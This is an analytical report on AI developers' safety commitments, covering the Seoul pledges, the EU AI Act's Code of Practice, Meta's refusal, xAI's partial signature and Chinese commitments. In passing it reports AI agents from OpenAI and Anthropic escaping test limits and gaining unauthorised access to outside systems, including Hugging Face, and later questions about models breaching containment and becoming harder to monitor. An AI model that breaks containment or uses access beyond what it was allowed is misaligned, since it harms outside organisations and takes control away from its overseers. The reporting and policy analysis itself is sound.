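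When companies sign but do not publish, the list of signatories becomes misleading. The UK government last updated its list three days before the deadline, so it cannot show which companies kept their commitments. Jimmy Pham, whom the Midas Project quoted in its announcement, warned that companies could gain "the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. A company that openly refuses to sign gets no such benefit, and people usually press it for its reasons, which others can then dispute.

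When some companies miss their commitments, others might follow. The parliamentarians asked how anyone could expect others to take the commitments seriously if industry leaders treated them as optional. The frameworks show little sign of this, since the leading companies kept revising theirs while Mistral and Zhipu had none. But new laws were also pushing the leading companies to maintain their frameworks, so the revisions are weak evidence of whether they would have kept the Seoul commitments without that pressure.

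On balance, signing and not publishing is better than refusing to sign, as long as somebody keeps a public record of which companies have published. METR has done this for the Seoul commitments with a single web page. Without such a record, signing and not publishing is probably worse than refusing, because the public gets no safety framework and does not know it is missing. Someone also has to use the record. The parliamentarians wrote to Google, which had published a framework and was late with a report, but not to Mistral, which had published no framework. The governments that announced the commitments could have removed most of the confusion by adding a column to their own list after the Paris summit to show which companies had published.

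A record of which companies published their frameworks would still leave out a good deal. OpenAI signed at Seoul and published its framework before the deadline, but in July 2026 several of its agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised concern about the incident and asked the government whether voluntary commitments remained sufficient.

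## Meta's refusal of the EU Code of Practice and what the law still requires of it

Meta kept its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and publicly explained why. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which must show in some other way that it complies.

### How the Code fits into the AI Act

Article 53 of the Act covers every company that provides general-purpose models in the EU. According to the European Commission's summary, quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it trained on. The Commission explains that companies building products on a model need the documentation to understand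 the model and meet their own legal obligations.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Its developer must notify the Commission but may argue that the model is an exception. The amount of computation is a crude measure of a model's danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

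Once Article 55 applies, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's list of risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 specifies how much testing is enough or how well a company must guard its model weights. Independent experts wrote the Code to fill in such details. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate, so a signatory may rely on the Code to show that it meets both articles.

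To meet the duty to protect model weights against theft, for example, a signatory follows the security measures in the Code's sixth safety commitment, and the AI Office checks whether it carries them out. Meta must instead choose its own measures, report them to the office and explain how they satisfy Article 55. The European Commission suggests that a company in Meta's position write a gap analysis comparing its measures with those in the Code. Meta may argue that a different measure works just as well, but the Code will still be the benchmark.

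### Meta's reasons and the reply to them

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kaplan objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not specify the measures. He also repeated a complaint by European businesses that the rules would throttle frontier AI in Europe and hold back the companies that build on it.

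Meta's complaint about the Code's scope has some substance. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Code's Copyright chapter also commits signatories to take steps against infringing outputs and to give rights holders a way to complain. Article 55 requires a developer to test its model but does not require outside testers, whereas the Safety and Security chapter normally calls for them. A company that reads the Act narrowly could reasonably say that the Code goes further. But Article 55 is so general that any usable guidance would have to add something to it, and the Act itself called for a code that would do so.

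The Commission found the Code adequate, which means that it covers everything the Act requires. The Code could still include measures that the Act does not require.

Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a signatory has a list of measures that the AI Office has already accepted, while a company that refuses must find out case by case what the office will accept. The Commission also made signing fairly low-risk. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and if the Commission updates the text, it can choose whether to sign the new version. In the summer of 2025 the Commission added that it would presume good faith if a new signatory had not yet put every measure in place.

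Google made some of the same criticisms but signed anyway. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced on 30 July 2025 that Google would join the Code, but warned in the same statement that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He was worried about departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Google and Meta disagreed less about the quality of the Code than about whether its faults were a reason not to sign, so a company's signature does not show that it approves of the Code.

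### What signing and refusing are worth

The Commission describes most of the practical differences in its published answers to companies. The entry on fines comes from Article 101 of the Act.

| | Company that signs | Company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Shows that it follows the Code | Chooses its own measures, reports them and justifies them |
| Supervision | The AI Office concentrates on whether it keeps to the Code | The AI Office may send more requests for information and for access to models |
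| Fines | The Commission takes Code commitments into account | No such commitments to take into account |
| Influence | Can take part in a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the Code | No place in the taskforce |
| Freedom | Follows the Code's measures or withdraws | Can use any measures that satisfy the Act |

The advantage of signing when it comes to fines is the hardest to value, because Article 101 does not specify how much weight the Commission should give to a company's commitments and there have been no fines so far. Signing also does not protect a company that claims to follow the Code but breaks the Act.

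The threat of extra requests is vague too, since the Commission wrote only that companies outside the Code "may" receive more of them. Its reason is that the AI Office knows less about how these companies comply, so it needs to ask more, including about changes to a model after its release. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) argued that the office could give other companies a real reason to sign if it visibly enforced this difference, and named Meta as the company with the clearest choice to make.

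Refusing mainly gives Meta the freedom to keep its own testing methods and leave out any measure it considers irrelevant to the law. Signing the Code and then campaigning against it would also be awkward, although Google seems to have done both. These benefits are modest because Meta still has to satisfy the same two articles, and they will be smaller still if the AI Office treats the Code as the minimum for everyone.

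### The AI Office's powers and staff

For a year, until the AI Office gained its powers in August 2026, nobody could enforce the Act's duties on model providers. Christoph describes three powers that the office can use in sequence, backed by fines:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a provider.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code.
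3. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can have the provider restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, so 3% would be almost $5 billion. The 7% ceiling given in some news reports applies to uses of AI that the Act bans, not to breaches of model providers' duties.

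A company can also settle by offering commitments that deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter, so a company that refused the Code could still end up with binding commitments of its own.

These powers do not yet cover every model. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. Meta therefore has another eight months to bring Llama 4, released in April 2025, into compliance, but anything it has released since the refusal must comply now.

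In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. It began holding them in 2025. This is a sensible way to supervise companies that know far more about their models than the regulator does, but the dialogues are private, so enforcement is hard to follow from outside.

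The office also has few staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 people in six teams at the end of July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding another 38, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, estimated that only about 35 people work on enforcement. She wanted them to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

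Enforcement against American companies also carries political risk. After the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of serious consequences. A large fine for Meta would probably get the same response. The Commission could still go ahead, as it did with Google, but it will want a strong case.

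### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Some reports give 29 August or 1 September, but those are the dates of later public statements about the requests. On Wednesday 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* carried an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers that week. She then wrote about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 August. The Commission confirmed them again on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

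The reports also disagree about who received which questions. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story, describes more than 30 companies receiving questions about safety and security in August and about transparency and copyright afterwards. Euractiv describes two sets of requests from the start, with safety questions going to some developers of the most advanced models and copyright questions going to more than 30 companies.

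Euractiv's account is more convincing. It is based on an interview with Virkkunen in the week of the requests, and it fits the Commission's statement that only a small number of companies provide models with systemic risk, so most of the 30 would have had little to report under Article 55. It also matches Mätzler's report that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on that article.

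The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

Virkkunen added that some advanced developers had not received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The absence of a request may therefore mean that the AI Office already has the information it needs, so the number of requests would be a poor measure of which companies worry it most.

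Nobody has publicly established whether Meta received a request. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Virkkunen later confirmed that Chinese companies were among them. When Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately.

Meta probably received the safety questions, because it provides one of the most advanced models in the EU and the AI Office cannot simply check it against the Code. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also lists Meta's models, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, among those involved in the hacking incidents that preceded the requests. It is less clear whether Meta received the copyright questions, because it had published a training summary for its newest model by July.

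### Two signatories under the closest scrutiny

The Commission has confirmed that it individually questioned two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which signed the whole Code. In the months before, AI agents from each company had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A Swiss agency report in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) shows that the Commission's demands were public by 12 October.

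On 25 November the European Commission itself described the questions in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, had contributed some of the questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

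The Commission has spoken only of requests for information, although Euronews called this an investigation. The Star describes such requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. By late November the office had not publicly gone beyond requests with anyone. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders in an open letter summarised by Uuk to make sure the office went further, using evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify those claims.

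The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents because they happened during tests. But Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle.

By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not clearly require this of Meta. The AI Office couldn't fine the two signatories just for breaking that commitment, but it could cite the Code when asking them to explain themselves.

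### How Meta has behaved in the EU

Meta's most important model since the refusal is Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reported that it launched on 8 April 2026 and that Meta's own benchmark results showed it to be competitive with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on many tasks. A model that capable almost certainly exceeds the training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so Article 55 should apply to it as well as Article 53.

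One public part of Meta's compliance is its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which Article 53 requires for Muse Spark. In it, Meta names its Irish subsidiary as the provider and lists the kinds of data it used, with a range for the amount of each. Meta had revised the document once by July. A rights holder can learn very little from ranges about whether a particular work is in the data. But Euractiv has reported that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none at all, so Meta, though outside the Code, has done at least as much on this duty as many other developers.

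Outsiders can see much less of the rest. Technical documentation goes to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, and Meta doesn't have to publish any gap analysis it may have written. Its safety framework is public. Meta issued a fuller version in 2026 as legal deadlines approached, which is some evidence that the law influenced the company even though it hadn't signed the code, but American deadlines may have mattered as much as European ones.

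Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice evidently did not delay Muse Spark's release in the EU. The training summary gives its EU release date as "4/8/26", which in the American style is 8 April, the day of the launch.

Meta's personal agent, also called Muse, reached the EU three months after the United States. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its EU launch on 7 December 2026, and StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026) dates the American launch to 8 September. The Code is an unlikely cause of the delay, because it concerns models and Meta had been offering a Muse model in the EU since April. An agent that books holidays and searches a user's saved videos also has to satisfy European data protection law, which seems a more plausible reason.

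That explanation has a precedent. In 2024, before the Code existed, Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of a dispute over privacy law. Signing the Code would not have resolved that dispute. If Meta holds back another model, it will be worth checking which law it cites before attributing the delay to its refusal of the Code.

### What the refusal has cost so far

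The refusal has not visibly hurt Meta. The AI Office has not publicly fined it, ordered an evaluation of its models or restricted any of them, and its leading model reached Europe on time. Meta has presumably paid for extra legal work and may have answered more questions than its rivals, but the expense would be minor for a company of its size.

Four months is too short to conclude that the consequences will stay minor. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first proceedings under that law within months, but none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office will also have years to act. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years.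 If the Commission adopts it, Meta could still face a fine in the 2030s for how it handled Muse Spark.

Signing has not visibly benefited companies either, since the two developers under the closest confirmed scrutiny are signatories. This is only weak evidence that signing has no benefit, because the AI Office had an obvious reason to question them. A fair test would need a public record of how the office treated a signatory and a non-signatory with similar incidents. Borak's mention of Meta suggests that such a pair may exist, but it is unclear how similar the incidents were, and any questions to Meta remain private.

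Refusing to sign the Code matters less than refusing the White House or Seoul commitments did. A company that refused those commitments had no obligations under them, but Meta must comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act even though it did not sign the Code, and the Commission can fine it if it fails to.

Signing still matters for how much Meta must do in practice to meet those duties. If the AI Office requires Meta's own measures to match the Code's, the refusal will have been mostly a political gesture, but if it accepts less, Meta will face lighter requirements than signatories under the same law. The second outcome is a real possibility because assessing a company's own system takes more work than checking a signatory against the Code, and the office has 38 safety specialists to cover every developer of advanced AI that sells into the EU.

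The Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. If it produces a new text, every signatory will have to decide whether to sign again, and by then they should have a better idea of the consequences Meta has faced for refusing.

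## xAI's signature of one chapter out of three

xAI signed the part of the Code of Practice that deals with catastrophic risk and declined the rest. One chapter out of three sounds like a small share, but it contains most of the Code. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counted 40 measures in all, five of them on copyright. The Safety and Security chapter has 32, which leaves three for Transparency.

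### What the signed chapter requires

The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits a developer to a sequence of steps:

1. Write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers.
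3. Test the model before release, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the results with limits set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead.
4. Protect the model weights against insiders and outside criminals. The chapter has in mind a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million. Models weaker than one that anybody can download are exempt.
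5. Give the AI Office a report on the model, with the test results and the reasons for releasing it, by the day it goes on the market.
6. Report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights.

A developer must also decide who is responsible for all this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the system is adequate. The simplest way to comply is to give the monitoring job to an executive who does not also run research or products.

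Signatories send most of the resulting documents to the AI Office. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may see very little of what they submit.

### What xAI declined, and why

The Transparency chapter gives developers a standard form for documenting a model. Jackson (2025), in *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, lists training data, licences, energy and computing power among the subjects it covers. The Copyright chapter involves more changes in conduct. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories commit to respecting machine-readable instructions from websites and avoiding sites flagged for piracy, and the chapter also has rules on infringing outputs and complaints.

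The law behind the two chapters xAI did not sign still applies to it. The European Commission explains that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way to prove compliance for that chapter only.

| Chapter | Duty in the AI Act | xAI's choice | How xAI must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Article 53: document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it | Declined | Report its own measures and explain why they are enough, for instance with a gap analysis |
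| Copyright | Article 53: have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Declined | The same |
| Safety and Security | Article 55: assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Signed | Follow the chapter |

xAI gave its reasons in a short statement, quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It said that it supported AI safety, that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and that the copyright provisions were clearly an over-reach. The copyright complaint resembles Meta's and has some substance for the same reason. The statement contains no specific objection to the Transparency chapter, and it is hard to see how a standard form could do profound damage to innovation.

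xAI's own copyright measures appear in SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the counterpart of Meta's summary for Muse Spark. (SpaceXAI is xAI's new name.) The company says that it leaves out posts by X users who have opted out and respects websites' instructions not to train on their content. It uses an American government list of piracy markets as "a signal" when deciding which sites to exclude. These measures are close to the chapter's rules on collecting data, though a signal is weaker than a commitment to stay away. Rights holders learn little else from the summary. It discloses more than a billion images and more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, but the only website it names as a source is X.

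### The safety framework

xAI had already promised a safety framework at Seoul. In February xAI (2025) published a draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development". It therefore covered nothing that xAI had released or was then building. xAI promised an update within three months and missed its deadline of 10 May, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, which cites the Midas Project.

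When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report that July, Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Fortune, 2025). Marks works for a competitor, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a report.

The final version of the framework is dated 20 August, more than three months late and a few weeks after xAI agreed to sign the EU chapter. xAI (2025) sets two numerical conditions for releasing a system. The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The first limit is meaningful, but the second is extremely lax, because a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. xAI set no numerical condition for cyberattacks and relied on training its models to refuse, on the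 grounds that outside testers had found them less capable than a human professional.

Many of the emergency measures xAI describes are optional. For example, xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system if running it would make a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely.

On 30 December xAI (2025) replaced this document with one written to comply with California's new law on frontier AI. The new version kept both numerical limits and the plan to add more. But the binding law changed the voluntary document in a small way. xAI had previously concentrated on events that could cause more than 100 deaths, and it now adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

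Neither version would satisfy the EU chapter by itself. The chapter requires measurable capability levels for each of the four compulsory risks, but xAI's two numbers measure how a model behaves, and harmful manipulation is not one of the framework's main categories. The public framework is therefore poor evidence that xAI is keeping its commitment, though it doesn't prove a breach, because xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller framework.

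### What xAI disclosed about Grok 4.6

xAI's reporting on individual models has improved since Grok 4. It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026 with a 40-page model card, about eleven pages of which concern safety. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the model with its normal safeguards complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use hacking requests and none of the requests in the child-safety tests. xAI deserves some credit for also publishing results that were worse than Grok 4.5's. Compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a set of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and dishonesty rose from 0.67% to 1.90% on a modified version of MASK.

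The card omits some of the details an outsider would most want. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 is below its framework's thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but gives no figures for those thresholds. The December framework has no such threshold either, and its only number in this area is for how often a model answers restricted questions. xAI may have revised the framework since. SpaceXAI also reports that outside evaluators confirmed the findings on hacking, but does not name the evaluators.

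In the card's section on research ability, SpaceXAI presents as an achievement that an early version of Grok 4.6 worked for five hours on making itself run faster. The model tried 297 changes, and three of the resulting code submissions are now in use. The EU chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, but the card does not assess it as a danger. The confidential report to the AI Office may include such an assessment.

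### The image scandal

xAI's most serious public failure involved image generation, which the Grok 4.6 card does not cover because the model produces only text. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Grok was still producing sexualised images of women and minors on 7 January, according to Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*.

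xAI announced technical restrictions that month. They did not solve the problem. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) described an investigation by *Wired* that found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website, including some of an American politician. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock market listing.

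The European Commission responded by opening an investigation under the Digital Services Act, and the investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. The Act requires X to assess the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The EU also banned AI "nudification" tools, effective the same week in December.

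It is less clear whether the scandal also falls under the chapter xAI signed. The chapter names child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the risks that signatories must consider. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can edit a photograph. xAI could therefore have considered the risk, decided it was not systemic, and still complied with the chapter's wording. If the AI Office considered the risk systemic, xAI would have had to send it a report within fifteen days, because the images infringed people's fundamental rights.

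Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chapter xAI signed requires a signatory to give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff and money. A frontier developer would find it hard to defend a team of three as enough, although the documents may not count everyone who worked on safety.

Most of the episodes in xAI's record fall outside its signature:

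| Episode | Rule that applies | Covered by the signed chapter? |
|---|---|---|
| Late safety framework, 2025 | Seoul commitments and xAI's own deadline | No, the deadline passed before xAI signed |
| Grok 4 without a safety report, July 2025 | Seoul commitments, which set no date for such reports | No, xAI had not yet signed |
| Sexualised images on X | Digital Services Act; since December 2026, also the EU ban on nudification tools | Only as a risk to consider |
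| Summary of training data | Article 53 of the AI Act | No |
| Hidden watermarks in Grok's text, November 2026 | The AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content | No |
| Risk assessment of Grok 4.6 | Article 55 of the AI Act | Yes |

xAI was acting on a legal duty when it watermarked Grok's text, although it had signed nothing about watermarking. According to 凤凰网's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), the company cited the AI Act and applied the watermarks worldwide, and they work by subtly influencing which words the model chooses. Customers' administrators can turn them off.

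### Whether the signature survived the merger

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to the investment research site Sacra. The company took the name SpaceXAI in July, SiliconANGLE reported in *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

The signature almost certainly carries over after xAI's acquisition. The European Commission still listed xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter in September, seven months later. The company's documents also suggest that the same company still provides the models under a new name and owner, though they disagree about its legal name. The training summary gives the provider as SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC", while the model card describes SpaceXAI as a trading name of XAI LLC.

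In its training summary, xAI answers "No" when asked whether it has signed a code with commitments on copyright opt-outs. This is correct because xAI never signed the Copyright chapter, so the answer does not indicate a withdrawal. There is no public sign that xAI has withdrawn from the chapter it did sign. Its signature would not automatically cover models that SpaceX released through another subsidiary.

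### Whether companies should be able to sign by chapter

The main argument for allowing companies to sign single chapters is that xAI would probably have signed nothing otherwise. It called parts of the Code profoundly detrimental, so it was unlikely to accept the whole text, and Meta had already refused all of it. Because the chapters were separate, xAI could accept the one on the most severe risks, which contains 32 measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The AI Office can now check xAI's work against the chapter more easily than it can check Meta's.

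Critics can reply that a company can call itself a signatory while dropping the duties that let others check its work. Training data is the best example. Vergnolle notes an accusation that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. xAI says in its training summary that it filters out illegal content, but outsiders cannot tell from a general description how well the filters work.

The Transparency chapter would not have told the public much more, which weakens this objection. Its documentation is not meant for the public, and Article 53 requires it anyway. The chapter xAI signed also requires the company to describe its training data to the AI Office. Rights holders lose more, because xAI has not committed to handling their complaints.

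It would be more worrying if a frontier developer signed the two easier chapters and left out Safety and Security. The rules allow this, but after more than a year xAI is still the only sizable company that the Commission lists as having signed just part of the Code.

Letting companies sign individual chapters therefore seems a reasonable compromise. The public struggles to check xAI mainly because the chapter it signed requires published summaries only under certain conditions and keeps the full reports confidential. The same limits apply to reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed all three chapters. When the Commission reviews the Code, it could improve outside scrutiny more by making the summaries compulsory than by forcing companies to sign all the chapters or none.

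## Chinese developers outside the Western commitments

xAI signed one chapter of the Code of Practice, but no large Chinese developer has signed any of it. Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, the search company Baidu and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not. Most of these companies have signed a separate set of safety commitments in China.

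| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | Chinese commitments of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes | No | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yes | No | Yes |
| 01.AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | Yes |
| Baidu | No | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | No | No | No |

### Which companies had the chance to sign

The Chinese frontier developers are holdouts from the Code of Practice, which any provider can sign, though the AI Act still binds them in the EU. Their position on the Seoul commitments is less clear. The organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, but *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) does not name them and cautions that the companies that stayed away did not necessarily lack interest. DeepSeek was little known outside China in May 2024, so the organisers may never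 have contacted it. But MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, so Chinese companies could still sign. DeepSeek was famous by then, and Alibaba had long been prominent, so both can probably be called holdouts from that date. They probably had no chance to sign either White House document.

### The commitments made in China

Seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), including Huawei, Tencent, a ByteDance subsidiary and the six companies in the table above. The alliance is an industry group that takes guidance from China's industry ministry, which also oversees CAICT, the think tank that announced the commitments.

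The text has six commitments. Companies promise to put a named person in charge of safety, to have specialists attack their models before release, and to protect both their data and their infrastructure. They also promise to tell the public about their models' limits and risks, and to research the dangers of newer applications such as AI agents. Some of the language is identical to that of the Seoul commitments, which Singer believes directly inspired the Chinese text. The two still differ in important ways:

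| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels of severe risk that the company will not tolerate, set in advance | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Duty to stop | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risk below its threshold | None |
| Testing | Focused on severe risks | Focused on general abilities and on uses such as healthcare, finance and law |
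| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Safety measures and each model's capabilities, limits and risks, with no deadline |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |

The most serious difference is that the Chinese text contains no duty to stop, so a signatory could find a severe risk in a model, mention it in the documentation, take whatever measures it thought appropriate and release the model without violating the commitments. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was not overregulating AI. But the Chinese text does address open-source models, which the Seoul text neglects.

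The ministry's involvement also gives the commitments more force than their wording suggests. Singer notes that the alliance's working group recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has reason to treat the alliance's commitments as possible future law.

In July 2025 a network of Chinese research institutions expanded an earlier set of commitments in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The new version added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to guard against AI misuse in high-risk situations. But it dropped the earlier text's reference to "uncontrollable elements" in agents, so it was not a straightforward improvement on frontier risks.

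*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. A commenter objected that no company had yet signed the new text, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first one. The commenter may well be right, since the published framework has no list of signatories.

The alliance has since added commitments on AI agents, which 13 companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT also runs safety evaluations, but it invites companies to register for them (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), so a developer can avoid these too.

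### Frameworks for severe risks

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. They also used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues considered this a significant step for China, but the framework didn't commit any leading company to anything.

DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will put each new model into one of three tiers before deciding whether to release its weights:

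1. L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the relevant area. DeepSeek can release them after an ordinary safety assessment.
2. L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They need extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval from an ethics committee.
3. L3 models match or exceed the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release their weights only if the committee approves and an assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety.

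ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will test models without its external filters before releasing their weights. This is the right test for an open model because people who download it don't get the filters, which run on DeepSeek's servers.

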